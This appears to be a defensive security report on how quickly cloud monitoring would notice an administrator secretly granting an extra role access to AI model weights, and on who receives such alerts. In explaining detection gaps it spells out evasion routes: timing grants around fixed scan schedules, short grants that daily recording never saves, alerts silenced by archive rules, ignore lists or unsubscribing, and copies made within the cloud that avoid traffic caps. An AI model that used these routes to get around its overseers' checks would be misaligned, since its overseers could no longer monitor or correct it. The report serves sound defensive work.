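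Delivery is often the slowest automated step in log-based detection. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, CloudTrail delivers logs an average of about five minutes after an API call, but AWS does not guarantee this time. Tracebit, a security company that uses these logs to detect intruders, processes events within seconds of receiving them and says the largest part of its delay is CloudTrail's delivery to storage. The delay can be far longer if the storage bucket is unreachable, in which case CloudTrail retries delivery for 30 days.

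The last part of the delay begins when the alert arrives, because a person can lose time by checking a dashboard that is out of date. Google's Compliance Manager, a posture scanner, lists each problem it finds on one page and shows the totals on separate dashboards. According to Google Cloud, a new finding can take up to 24 hours to affect those totals, and a change to a resource can take up to 48 hours to appear on the dashboards. Amazon's storage console updates a similar summary, of buckets shared outside the account, once a day, according to AWS's *Reviewing bucket access using IAM Access Analyzer for S3*.

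Old alerts can also mislead. Security Hub CSPM, Amazon's posture scanner, marks a finding as resolved when someone fixes a problem that a periodic check found. According to AWS's *Schedule for running security checks*, the finding still appears as resolved if the problem returns before the next periodic check. AWS's example is an encryption key whose rotation someone turns on and then off again, but a forbidden grant that an administrator restored between two periodic checks could presumably go unnoticed in the same way.

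### The chance that a periodic check finds a grant

Suppose a scanner checks the live permissions at a regular interval T, and an administrator adds a grant at a random moment and removes it after a time d. The next check is equally likely to come at any point during the following interval, and it finds the grant only if it comes before the removal. So:

chance that a check finds the grant = d/T, or 1 if d is longer than T

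average wait for a lasting grant = T/2

A daily scan has about an 8% chance (2/24) of catching a grant that lasts two hours. If the grant stays in place, the scan will find it, after 12 hours on average and 24 at most. To catch every two-hour grant, the scanner has to run at least every two hours.

Repeating the grant raises the risk for the administrator. Someone who copies the weights in ten two-hour sessions, on different days and at random times, has a 58% chance that at least one session overlaps a scan:

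1 − (1 − 2/24)¹⁰ ≈ 58%

Both calculations assume that the administrator doesn't know the schedule. If the scan always runs at 3:00, a grant that begins at 3:05 can last almost 24 hours with no chance of detection. Running the scan at a random time each day keeps the administrator from planning around it and restores the 8% chance of detecting a two-hour grant. Scanning more often is better, but randomising the time takes almost no extra work.

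### Documented delays

The providers' figures cover different parts of the time a grant takes to surface, so a shorter delay in the table may not mean that a person learns of the grant sooner. Besides the pages already named, the figures come from AWS's *Recording Frequency*, Google Cloud's *When to expect findings in Security Command Center*, Microsoft's *Get compliance data of Azure resources* and *The wait is over*, the security company Wiz's announcement of a faster version of its posture scanner.

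| Tool | Documented delay |
|---|---|
| Argo CD, checking Git for new versions | 120 seconds, plus a random extra of up to 60 seconds |
| Flux, checking live objects | The interval the operator sets, which should be at least 60 seconds |
| HCP Terraform drift check | 24 hours in HashiCorp's example |
| AWS Config, continuous recording | AWS promises "immediate detection" but gives no figure |
| AWS Config, daily recording | Up to 24 hours |
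| Security Hub CSPM | 12 or 24 hours between periodic checks; other checks run when Config delivers a change |
| Access Analyzer, access from outside the zone of trust | Up to 30 minutes after most policy changes; up to 6 or 24 hours in some cases |
| Access Analyzer, access from inside | The next daily scan |
| CloudTrail log delivery | About 5 minutes on average |
| Event Threat Detection, Google's log-based detector | Generally under 15 minutes after the log entry |
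| Compliance Manager, Google's posture scanner | Several minutes for checks that start after a change; otherwise 16 or 38 hours between batches, depending on the customer's plan |
| Azure Policy, Microsoft's rule checker | About 15 minutes after a resource changes; a full check every 24 hours |
| Wiz's faster scanner | "Minutes" in the company's example |

Some of the shortest delays don't apply to the third role. An edit in the AWS console won't surface until the add-on that reads AWS detects it, however quickly Argo CD and Flux work. Access Analyzer's 30-minute delay applies only to access from outside the zone of trust. The daily internal analysis would report the role, but it would miss a two-hour grant about 92% of the time.

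The 30-minute figure has exceptions. According to AWS, findings can take up to six hours if someone changes a multi-region access point, a single address for buckets in several regions. If CloudTrail fails to deliver a log, or central administrators change a resource control policy, the analyser doesn't rescan the affected resource until its next periodic scan, within 24 hours. So if a central administrator lifts the cap on who can read the weights, and this gives an outside account access, the finding could take a day.

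On Google Cloud, the delay depends on which check would detect the grant. Google Cloud's *Cloud controls that support batch scanning only* lists checks that are never triggered by a change, including one for automatic grants to default service accounts. For customers on the cheapest plan, every check runs only in the 38-hour batch. Google's older scanner, Security Health Analytics, runs batches every day or every 48 hours, but Google has disabled it for new customers.

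Delays at different stages can also add up. Azure Policy sends a notification only after it has evaluated the changed resource, and Microsoft's *Reacting to Azure Policy state change events* allows up to 20 minutes for that notification. If this is added to the 15 minutes for evaluation, the notification might arrive 35 minutes after the change, and someone would still have to read it.

Wiz's example concerns a publicly accessible search database. To report the third role as quickly, the scanner would need a rule that contains the approved list.

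### How daily recording can leave no trace

With daily recording, AWS Config saves a resource's latest state at the end of each 24-hour period, and only if that state differs from the last one saved. If an administrator adds and removes a grant within one period, the grant therefore does not appear in Config's history.

Suppose Config has already saved the bucket's policy with its two approved roles. On Monday the administrator adds the third role at 10:00 and removes it at noon.

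| Moment | Live bucket policy | Continuous recording | Daily recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00, the administrator adds the third role | 3 roles | Saves a policy with 3 roles | Saves nothing |
| 12:00, the administrator removes it | 2 roles | Saves a policy with 2 roles | Saves nothing |
| End of the 24-hour period | 2 roles | Saves nothing | Saves nothing, because the policy matches the last saved version |

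If Config records daily, its history for Monday will show an unchanged policy, and any rule triggered by Config delivering a change won't run. CloudTrail should still contain both of the administrator's calls.

Config would record the third role if the grant were still in place at the end of the period. Daily recording therefore has the same 8% chance as a daily scan of catching a two-hour grant made at a random time.

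AWS compared continuous and daily recording in a simulated development environment where short computing jobs start and finish within an hour. In a day, continuous recording saved 505 descriptions of container services, 10 of small programs called Lambda functions and 2 of encryption keys. Daily recording saved none. The test covered temporary resources rather than grants, but daily recording would miss a grant made and removed between recordings for the same reason.

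AWS recommends daily recording to reduce costs and "alert fatigue", people's tendency to ignore alerts when they get too many. Neither is a good reason to use it for a bucket of model weights, whose policy should rarely change. AWS's published prices were $0.003 for each description saved continuously and $0.012 for each one saved daily, so daily recording saves money only on resources that change more than four times a day. On a day with one lasting change, daily recording would cost four times as much and reveal less.

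A company can set the recording frequency separately for each type of resource. It could record servers daily and keep recording buckets, roles and policies continuously. That avoids most of the extra alerts without missing short-lived grants.

### How long it takes to copy the weights

A time to surface is short enough only if a person can act before the recipient has copied the model. Copying time depends on the size of the weights and the speed of the connection:

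copying time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

The weights in the running example take up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second, 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit and 44 hours at 100 megabits.

The next table shows how much time a person would have to stop the copy after each kind of detector produces its result, if copying starts as soon as the grant takes effect. It uses the longest wait for scheduled scans and CloudTrail's average for the log alert.

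| Detector and delay | Time left at 10 gigabits per second | Time left at 1 gigabit | Time left at 100 megabits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail alert, 5 minutes | 22 minutes | 4.4 hours | 44 hours |
| Event Threat Detection or Azure Policy, 15 minutes | 12 minutes | 4.2 hours | 44 hours |
| Access Analyzer for outside access, 30 minutes | None | 3.9 hours | 44 hours |
| Google's 16-hour batch | None | None | 28 hours |
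| Daily scan | None | None | 20 hours |
| Google's 38-hour batch | None | None | 6 hours |

At 10 gigabits per second, only the fastest methods leave any time to remove the role, and an engineer would have to be awake and ready to do it. At 1 gigabit, methods that react to a change leave about four hours, which is enough for a team on call but not for one that reads its alerts the next morning. At 100 megabits, even a daily scan leaves most of a day.

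A scheduled scan could also happen to run while the grant is in place. If the administrator removes the grant as soon as the copy is complete, a daily scan has a 2% chance of finding it when the data is copied at 10 gigabits per second and a 19% chance at 1 gigabit per second. At 100 megabits per second, the scan is certain to find it because the copying takes longer than a day.

A program can remove any unapproved reader as soon as the log entry arrives, without waiting for a person. If it acted after five minutes, the recipient would have copied about 19% of the weights at 10 gigabits per second, or 2% at 1 gigabit per second. A partial copy is probably much less useful than a complete one, though the administrator could restore the role so that copying could continue. At the highest speeds, an organisation-level rule that refuses the edit is much safer than any detector, because it prevents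 copying from starting.

### Limits on outbound traffic

A developer can't do much to speed up CloudTrail, but it can slow down copying of the weights by capping the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold them, as Anthropic does. A model's users mostly receive text, which is much smaller than the weights, so a fairly strict cap need not disrupt the service.

The highest safe rate follows from how long detection and response take together:

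highest safe rate = size of the weights ÷ (detection delay + response time)

Suppose a developer allows eight hours for someone to respond, enough to cover a night. With a daily scan, the developer has to plan for 32 hours in total, which limits outbound traffic to about 140 megabits per second. With a log alert that arrives after five minutes, the limit can be about 550 megabits per second. That leaves nearly four times as much room for legitimate traffic, but the eight-hour human response then accounts for almost all of the total delay.

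The cap should apply to all outbound connections together, because otherwise a thief could split the copy among several. The developer should also set the cap low enough to allow for compression. Someone who can run programs next to the weights could shrink the model by storing each number less precisely, with some loss of quality. Shrinking it from 2 TB to 0.5 TB would cut the copying time at 100 megabits per second from 44 hours to 11, which is less than the longest wait for a daily scan.

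A copy made inside the same cloud may avoid the cap, because AWS can copy files between buckets without sending them through the developer's servers. If the third role can write to a bucket in an accomplice's AWS account, it can have AWS copy the weights there, and the accomplice can download them later at any speed. The developer also needs to stop every identity that can read the weights from writing to buckets outside the organisation, and to keep outside accounts from reading the weights bucket.

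Even a strict cap only slows someone copying the weights. If none of the developer's detectors covers the route the administrator used, the copying can continue for several days without anyone noticing.

### A Treasury account that could write as well as read

A court case over access to US government payment systems provides an example, with known dates, of live permissions that exceeded what officials had approved. Gioeli (2025), then a senior official at the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, described the incident under penalty of perjury in *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli*. The bureau, which makes payments for most federal agencies, had agreed to give one employee from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative, read-only access to several payment systems.

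On 5 February 2025, the bureau gave the employee access to the database of the Secure Payment System, through which agencies submit payments. Database administrators supervised the first session by video. On the morning of 6 February, the bureau discovered that the account had permission to write as well as read. Administrators changed it to read-only and began a forensic investigation. The initial review found that the employee had used the database only during the supervised session and had taken no unauthorised actions. Gioeli believed that the employee never knew about the extra permission.

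*Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls*, an April 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, supports the central facts. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, the auditors found that the bureau had inadvertently given the employee temporary access to create, modify and delete data in one of three payment systems. They found no evidence that anyone had changed the data.

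This was a mistake in a government database rather than a secret grant in a cloud account, and Gioeli doesn't explain how the bureau discovered it. But the employee was under unusually close supervision. By Gioeli's account, the bureau logged everything the employee did on a bureau laptop, blocked USB drives and cloud storage, and watched for attempts to send out sensitive data. These measures could still miss a wrong permission, because a person can hold write access without using it. In its account of the audit, however, MeriTalk reports that the bureau supplied the laptop without making sure that the employee had agreed to its security rules or that data couldn't leave the bureau.

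The extra permission surfaced the next morning, but investigators were still examining the logs to confirm that the employee had changed nothing when Gioeli's affidavit reached the court on 11 February. If an AI developer noticed a grant equally late, someone could take a 2 TB model overnight over a 1 gigabit-per-second connection, and the developer's investigators might need several more days to establish whether anyone had.

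## Who receives drift alerts and whether an administrator can silence them

An alert about the third role achieves nothing if only the administrator who added the role reads it. Ordinary drift settings can easily lead to this. HashiCorp recommends notifying a workspace's administrators and owners when a check finds a problem, and AWS advises each account's administrators to subscribe to its drift notices. That makes sense for innocent drift, because those people know the system and can repair it. But in the running example, Keller administers the account that holds the weights, so the alert would go to the person who made the grant.

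An administrator may also be able to stop an alert before anyone receives it, because every part of a monitoring system has settings that somebody must be able to change.

### The path from a change to a decision

Suppose the developer uses AWS Config to monitor the weights bucket. The table shows the third role at each of six steps, and the last column gives the usual way to take control of that step away from the people being monitored.

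| Step | What should happen | Who can usually change the setting | What would remove that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The configuration recorder saves a bucket policy with three readers | Administrators of the account that holds the weights | An organisation-level rule against stopping or editing the recorder |
| Rule | A rule detects a reader who isn't on the approved list | The same administrators, or anyone who can edit the list | An organisation-level rule that protects this rule, and a second person's approval for edits to the list |
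| Finding | A monitoring service opens a finding, which is its record of the problem | Administrators of the account that runs the service | Running the service from a separate security account |
| Notification channel | The service sends a message to its subscribers | Administrators of the account that owns the channel | Keeping the channel in the security account, with an organisation-level rule against changes |
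| On-call reader | An engineer reads the message | Whoever sets the on-call schedule | A second recipient whom engineering managers can't remove |
| Decision | The engineer removes the role's access or accepts it | The engineer | A second person's approval before anyone closes the finding |

The notification channel can have several parts. AWS Control Tower, a service that sets up many accounts with standard rules and monitoring, creates an audit account for security staff. According to AWS's *Drift prevention and notification*, a change in a rule's verdict sends a message to a "topic", an address that passes messages on to subscribers. A small program forwards the message to a second topic, which emails the audit account's address. Even if every other setting is correct, no emails arrive until someone confirms the subscription.

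Once a subscription is confirmed, the problem is too many messages. AWS's *Compliance notifications by SNS in the audit account* calls these topics "extremely noisy, by design", because Config sends a message whenever it discovers a new resource. AWS suggests that administrators filter out the kinds of message they don't want, but that filter is another setting that can hide the third role.

### Why people suppress alerts

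Suppression means any setting that keeps a difference between declared policy and live permissions from being recorded, reported or emailed to someone. All the documented kinds have legitimate uses, and most leave evidence elsewhere.

| Setting | Legitimate use | What could still reveal the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a recorder or controller | Saving money, or keeping a controller from undoing an emergency fix | The change log |
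| Excluding a resource type | Avoiding fees for resources that change constantly | The change log |
| Ignoring a field | Letting another program, such as an autoscaler, manage it | The change log |
| Archiving a finding | Clearing away access that someone has approved | The archive |
| Unsubscribing a recipient | Removing someone who has changed jobs | The finding itself, and messages to other recipients |
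| Shortening log retention | Limiting storage costs and the personal data a company holds | Alerts already sent, and copies of the log kept elsewhere |

A workspace's administrators can normally turn health checks on or off, but the owners of the Terraform organisation can enforce checks on every workspace, overriding the administrators' choice. HashiCorp lists reasons to check only some workspaces. The checks may send too many requests to the cloud provider or overload a company's own Terraform servers, and fixing every difference creates work. Avoiding that work is a poor reason to skip checks on permissions, because an unapproved reader would still have access.

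Excluding resource types from the recorder usually saves money. Pulumi's *Configure AWS Config Recorders* explains that large accounts leave out resources that change often. By default, a customer-managed recorder also leaves out users, groups, roles and standalone policies, according to AWS's *Working with the configuration recorder*. Config would still save the weights bucket's policy. Unless the developer had changed the default, though, it would not save a new version of the third role, so a grant attached to that role would be missing from Config's history.

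Archiving is riskiest when a rule does it in advance. AWS's *Archive rules* gives the example of automatically archiving every Access Analyzer finding for a bucket to which a company regularly grants access. A rule like this for the weights bucket, which the training and serving roles read every day, would also archive the finding about the third role. A safer rule matches both the bucket and one approved role, so any other reader still produces an active finding.

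Archiving a single finding by hand hides less. AWS says that Access Analyzer creates a new finding if a reader it has already reported gains different permissions, so someone who archives the finding about the training role's read access would still get a new one if the role later gained write access to the bucket. Archived findings also stay available, and people can restore them to the active list, according to AWS's *Archive IAM Access Analyzer findings*.

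Amazon GuardDuty, which looks for signs of attack in a company's cloud activity, treats suppressed findings in a similar way. According to AWS's *Suppression rules in GuardDuty*, GuardDuty keeps them for 90 days but does not forward them to the services companies use for alerts. It also stops using them to detect multi-stage attacks. AWS therefore recommends writing a suppression rule only after a finding has repeatedly proved to be a false alarm, and keeping the rule narrow. That would be a good standard for drift alerts too.

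Shorter log retention can leave investigators without evidence, although it does not stop an alert. If a company keeps its logs for 30 days and an auditor reads them every 90 days, the auditor sees only a third of the period. Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer sentenced to six years in prison over the theft of his employer's data, altered log retention policies to conceal unauthorised activity, according to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

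### What a severity filter removes

A filter can unintentionally hide a grant. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, tested tfdrift, a tool that sorts Terraform drift into four levels of severity so that engineers can read the important changes first. The tool gets the changes from Terraform and compares each one with a list of patterns, each of which names a resource type and one of its attributes.

Changes to access rules count as critical, and changes to server capacity or storage encryption count as high. Changes to tags and descriptions count as low. Any change that matches no pattern counts as medium.

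The test took place in an AWS environment with more than 150 workspaces and 847 resources. Bhagvanthakur introduced 62 changes, of which 34 came from autoscaling, 11 were operational, 9 concerned metadata such as tags, and 8 affected security. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Setting | Alerts | Security changes reported | Share of alerts about security |
|---|---|---|---|
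| Report every change | 62 | 8 of 8 | 13% |
| Report only high and critical changes | 17 | 7 of 8 | 41% |
| The same, with a list of changes to ignore | 12 | 7 of 8 | 58% |

Bhagvanthakur reports that filtering retained 94% of the security changes, but 7 of 8 is 87.5%. The sample of eight is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to almost 100%, and Bhagvanthakur cautions that the result shows a direction more than a reliable figure. The drop in alerts also depends on the mix of changes. More than half of the changes came from autoscaling, which is easy to filter, so a company with less autoscaling would probably see a smaller drop.

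The tool missed a change to a Lambda function's runtime, the software environment in which that small program runs. It rated the change medium, presumably because no pattern covered it, and the threshold then filtered it out. The third role would probably count as critical if it appeared in the bucket's policy. But if an administrator granted access through a type of resource the list doesn't cover, the change would be rated medium and nobody would receive an alert.

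The patterns also don't account for a resource's contents or its new value. A bucket of test images gets the same rating as a bucket of model weights, and adding a reader gets the same rating as removing one. Bhagvanthakur lists both as future work.

An ignore list can hide even a critical change, because tfdrift drops the changes on that list before it rates the rest. The paper's example is a harmless one that ignores the number of servers an autoscaler sets. But if an engineer added bucket policies to the list to silence alerts from a temporary-access tool, the list would also hide the third role, as with the Flux ignore rule described earlier.

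Failed scans in the test deserve as much attention as the missed change. At first, 80% of the workspaces could not complete a scan because files containing their variable values were missing. Once tfdrift could find such files automatically, the success rate rose to 85%, which still left about one workspace in seven unchecked. To someone who reads only the alerts, a workspace that failed its scan looks the same as one without drift. HCP Terraform can notify people when a check fails to finish, and the developer should turn on these notifications wherever Terraform manages access to the weights.

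Severity filters are still useful for general drift, but the developer should handle any change in who can read the weights with a separate alert rule that has no severity threshold or ignore list.

### A separate account and locks on the recorder

Moving a monitoring service into a separate security account prevents the people it monitors from changing its settings. AWS's *Understanding the relationship between GuardDuty administrator account and member accounts* explains that a company can make one account the GuardDuty administrator for its whole organisation. Keller could then see the weights account's findings but could not archive them, write suppression rules or turn the service off. Accounts that join by invitation instead can withdraw from the administrator's supervision, so that arrangement is much weaker.

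The recorder has to run in the account it records, so it needs a different kind of protection. AWS's *Mandatory controls* describes the service control policies that Control Tower applies. One blocks attempts to stop or delete a configuration recorder, change what it covers or where it delivers its records, or shorten how long Config keeps them. Others protect stored logs, log retention settings and notification topics. Nearly all exempt a single role, which Control Tower uses in the accounts it manages. That role needs the same protection as the deployment role.

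Most of these locks cover only what Control Tower created. The lock on recorders covers every recorder, but the lock on Config rules covers only rules with Control Tower's tag. A rule that the developer wrote to compare the weights bucket with its approved readers would need its own lock. The developer should put that lock in a separate policy, because AWS's *Control limitations* warns that updating Control Tower's setup replaces any edits to its standard policies. An update also restores a standard lock that someone has weakened.

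The standard locks also change over time. A shorter AWS guide, also called *Mandatory controls*, lists four locks on CloudTrail among those that Control Tower enforces, though it directs readers to the full reference for the current list. According to that reference, Control Tower stopped deploying the four in version 4.0 of its standard setup because they protected a kind of log that only versions up to 2.9 created. A developer should check which locks are live in its own accounts, since they can differ from the documented ones, as bucket policies can.

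An organisation's rules no longer apply to an account that leaves it. AWS's *Best practices for the management account* recommends a rule that prevents accounts from leaving or closing themselves. Organisations created in the AWS console after 10 July 2026 have this rule automatically, but customers have to add it to older ones.

### When monitoring changes or falls silent

Even with locks in place, someone should be alerted to any change to the monitoring itself. By default and at no extra charge, AWS Config records when someone starts, stops or deletes its recorder or changes which resources it covers. The software company Elastic offers a ready-made rule, *AWS Configuration Recorder Stopped*, that searches the change log every ten minutes and raises a high-severity alert if someone has stopped the recorder. Elastic's rule is the better safeguard because it doesn't rely on the service that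 someone has interfered with.

Control Tower can also report when someone edits one of its service control policies or detaches it from a group of accounts. According to AWS's *Types of governance drift*, customers on version 4.0 or later no longer receive these notices through the notification topics. The notices go instead to an event service in the organisation's management account, where someone has to write a rule to pass them on. A company that upgraded without writing the rule would stop receiving the notices, even though nobody had decided to turn them off.

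Some failures stop alerts without producing an event, such as when an email address stops working or a scanner's password expires. Control Tower handles one such case well. If it has received no status update from Security Hub CSPM, Amazon's posture scanner, for more than 24 hours, it can report the missing updates as drift.

An AI developer could test the whole path the same way, by making a harmless change on a schedule, similar to the planted grants described earlier. The recipient knows when to expect each alert and raises the alarm if it doesn't arrive. With a daily test, a broken channel could go unnoticed for a day, while copying the weights takes 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second. An hourly test would reveal the failure with several hours to spare. The recipient should be someone other than the administrators who run the test, because those administrators could falsely report that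 the alert had arrived.

### Who watches the top-level account

Service control policies do not apply to the management account, from which central administrators run the whole organisation. According to AWS, they do apply to an account to which those administrators have delegated a service, so they also restrict the security account.

Central administrators can also remove restrictions on everyone else by turning off the service control policy feature. AWS then detaches every such policy from every account, and people have to reattach them by hand after turning the feature back on. If a developer relies on these policies to protect its weights, a change to this setting should trigger an alert that reaches someone at any hour.

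Control Tower doesn't close the gap. AWS says Control Tower does not check for drift in other services that work with the management account, including CloudTrail and Config. Its warnings go to the email addresses of the management account and the audit account, according to AWS's *Track Alerts Through Amazon Simple Notification Service*. The management account's address may belong to the people who made the change. From version 4.0 onwards, the notices also start in the management account, so its administrators control whether anyone else receives them.

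The security account can read GuardDuty's findings for the organisation and turn GuardDuty back on if someone disables it in the management account. It can turn it back on only if the management account has not deleted the permissions that GuardDuty needs, so the security team can supervise the central administrators this way only while those administrators allow it.

AWS recommends giving very few people access to the management account and keeping ordinary resources in other accounts. It also recommends a monthly or quarterly review of who can reach the account's email address, password, second sign-in factor and phone number. AWS's *The management account, trusted access, and delegated administrators* adds that companies should delegate powers to other accounts, such as a security account, where they can. These measures reduce the number of people who could misuse the account, but they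 don't reveal what the remaining people do, and a quarterly review is far too slow to protect model weights.

The developer could give one person the password for the management account's most powerful login and another person the second factor, so that neither could sign in alone. Each would need a deputy, because AWS warns against making account recovery depend on a particular individual. The developer could also send a copy of the account's log to storage outside the organisation, owned by someone the central administrators can't overrule. If staff rarely need to use the account, the storage owner can ask about every session. The central administrators could still cut off the copy, but the owner would notice that it had stopped.

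### The case for a recipient outside engineering

Whoever owns that outside copy has to be independent of the people whose actions it records. A security team that reports to the same executive as the administrators may not be independent, because an executive who ordered a secret grant could tell both teams that the matter was closed.

Drift alerts could go to internal audit, a department that checks whether a company's controls work and reports directly to the board, not to the managers it examines. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that AI developers set one up. It would examine access controls, logging and the protection of model weights, among other things. It would also test whether monitoring produces alerts that people can act on, and whether responders can contain an incident under real conditions.

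Testing live controls matters because an organization can document its security well and still be insecure. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies when attackers broke in through known but unpatched flaws in 2017. A developer could likewise have an excellent written procedure for drift alerts but send them to a mailbox that nobody opens.

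Gomez and colleagues also discuss continuous auditing, in which software tests controls constantly instead of waiting for a scheduled review. They consider it best suited to technical controls whose state changes quickly, which would include cloud permissions. It is also the least mature option they examine, and it leaves open who checks the auditing software.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for outside auditors who would have deep access to confidential information and publish conclusions that investors, customers and governments could rely on. They want automated monitoring of anything that could quickly make a conclusion out of date, such as "configuration drift". Suppose an auditor has certified that only two roles can read the weights. If a third role gains access, that statement becomes false, and an auditor who learns of it can withdraw the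 certificate. This gives the company another reason to use drift alerts, besides stopping theft.

Outside audits can also miss what a company is determined to hide. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Only the highest level would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

Neither group proposes sending auditors individual drift alerts as they happen. But the problem with the management account is a good reason to do so for alerts about the weights, because no technical setting inside the organisation can fully restrain the people who control all the settings. Those people would find it much harder to silence an auditor who already has a copy of the alert and answers to the board.

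### What outsiders would and wouldn't be good at

An auditor may not know what "eval-sandbox" is or whether it needs to read the weights, and so could mistake an emergency fix for theft or accept a weak excuse because it sounds technical. This is much less of a problem if the auditor only has to check whether a second person approved this reader before the access went live. A program can look that up and put the answer in the alert. Auditors on the company's staff would also learn its systems over time. Gomez and colleagues caution that internal auditors who come from technical teams could end up auditing controls they helped design, and mention a cooling-off period as a safeguard.

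Sending alerts to more people also creates a new way for information to leak. Role names, bucket names and details of a gap in the defences would help a thief. Gomez and colleagues judge this risk lowest with an in-house audit team, which works within the company's existing security, and highest when a company outsources the whole audit function. They find the best balance in a mixed arrangement, where an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and decides how much they may see. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on company premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

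A drift alert can be useful while revealing very little. It could state only that an unapproved identity gained read access to a protected model at 21:42, and give a reference number. The recipient doesn't need access to the cloud or the model weights. The program that writes the alerts should run in the security account, and an in-house auditor should compare a sample of them with the original log, because anyone who can edit the program could make it produce false alerts or leave out details.

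The objection about speed is correct. An auditor or a board member can't replace the on-call engineer, because someone could copy the weights in 27 minutes over a fast connection. Companies typically audit even high-risk areas once a year, and a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, according to Gomez and colleagues.

The auditor would make sure that somebody answers the alert. The auditor needs only two kinds of message for this, about an unapproved reader of the weights or a change in the monitoring. Both should be rare enough for one person to follow up every time. If nobody other than Keller explains Keller's grant in writing within a day, the auditor takes it to the board.

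## What AI developers disclose and how their detection has performed

Outsiders can judge an AI developer's defences only by what it publishes. Anthropic has published a list of controls on its model weights, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have described incidents that their monitoring caught late or missed. The incidents are better evidence, because a list of controls shows little about how often those controls fail. But none of the incidents involved someone secretly granting access to weights.

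### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the company's current safety policy, lists ten controls on the weights of its more dangerous models. The table shows how seven of these controls would probably affect the running example, in which Keller adds a third role to the weights bucket's policy.

| Stated control | Likely effect on the running example |
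|---|---|
| A second employee approves requests for access to weights | Stops the grant if the rule also covers edits to the bucket's policy |
| Cloud rules keep weights out of storage beyond the company's security perimeter | Stops a copy to an accomplice's own account, but perhaps not a copy to another company bucket |
| Holders of privileged cloud identities sign in again every hour | Little, because Keller can sign in again |
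| Only approved devices can sign in to systems that hold weights | Little, because Keller has an approved laptop |
| Sensitive operations work only from approved network locations | Little against Keller, but may stop an accomplice working from elsewhere |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Slow the copying, though Anthropic gives no rate |
| Central monitoring with automated anomaly detection | May reveal the edit, though Anthropic gives no delay |

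The remaining three are a list of approved software for employees' devices, hardware security keys and barriers between networks. They mostly hinder outsiders trying to get the kind of access Keller already has.

Second-person approval matters most here. Anthropic describes it as applying to requests for access, but an administrator can edit a policy in the cloud console without making a request. The control would stop Keller only if AWS blocked edits that a second person hadn't approved, as in the organisation-level rules described earlier. Anthropic withheld part of its description of this control for public safety reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it works that way.

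Anthropic published a second Risk Report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic again listed ten controls but redacted caveats on six without identifying which six. Hiding weaknesses from thieves is reasonable, but it means readers can't assume any particular control works as described.

In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request an external review. The AI commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report and recommends that it do so next time.

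### The exclusion of insiders with access

Anthropic aims to protect these weights from most attackers who don't work for a government, and from "unsophisticated insiders". This goal excludes sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as any insiders who have standing access to the systems that handle the weights or can request temporary access.

The definition of a sophisticated insider depends only on access, although the word "sophisticated" suggests skill. Keller, who administers the account that holds the weights, would qualify from the first day in the job, regardless of skill. The definition also covers any engineer who is allowed to request temporary access, which could be a large group at a company whose staff work with models every day. Read literally, it might even cover some employees of the cloud companies whose machines run the models.

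Anthropic therefore doesn't claim that its protections would stop an attacker in the third role. They might still do it, since second-person approval and traffic limits also apply to attackers outside the target. But if Keller succeeded, the theft would not contradict Anthropic's promises.

Until 14 May 2025, the exclusion was narrower. Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its change history (Anthropic, 2026). The company narrowed its security target at about the time it first had to meet it, since it adopted the stronger protections that same month for the release of its model Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

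Anthropic deserves credit for saying openly that defending against such insiders would take more security investment than it has made so far. According to the blogger, it added in August that no frontier developer currently meets that standard.

### Plans to review cloud changes

Anthropic has come closest to describing drift detection in a set of non-binding plans from October 2024, preserved in the policy's change history. It planned to require engineers to define all new production infrastructure as code and to have the security team review infrastructure changes. It also planned to conduct "regular audits" of its cloud environments and promptly fix any gaps, and to monitor access to model weights both manually and automatically.

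These plans combine a declared policy with scanning and log alerts. Anthropic said many of the measures were already in place but didn't say how often the audits would happen. The infrastructure rule covered only new systems, so a bucket someone had created by hand before the rule might still have been missing from the files.

Another plan was to set out fake model weights as bait. Nobody has a legitimate reason to read them, so any access is suspicious. This could catch an accomplice who searches the company's storage for models, but not Keller, who knows which bucket is real and can grant access to that one alone.

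Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), last updated in October, gives the company's current goals. One is that by January 2027 it will keep central records of all its critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. This could help detect a grant like Keller's, if permission changes count as critical activities. The goal also suggests that Anthropic doesn't yet keep such complete records. Another goal is to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027.

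Anthropic removes some details from the public roadmap, partly so that attackers don't learn too much about its current defences. It shares the full version with all full-time employees. Keller would therefore know about weaknesses that outside researchers can't examine.

### Intervals and recipients that nobody publishes

A search of Anthropic's and OpenAI's public documents found no statement of how often either company compares live permissions with declared ones, who receives an alert when access to model weights changes, or who may suppress that alert.

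Developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret, since an administrator who knows the scan times can plan around them. But a developer could commit to a maximum delay and say that at least one recipient works outside engineering, without revealing the schedule or anyone's name. OpenAI has published a target of this kind for alerts about its models' behaviour.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets security goals using five levels that RAND defined in its study of model weights. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, it recommends protection roughly at RAND's second level. The third level is the first meant to withstand insiders. Goals set this way specify which attackers a developer hopes to stop, but not how quickly it would detect one.

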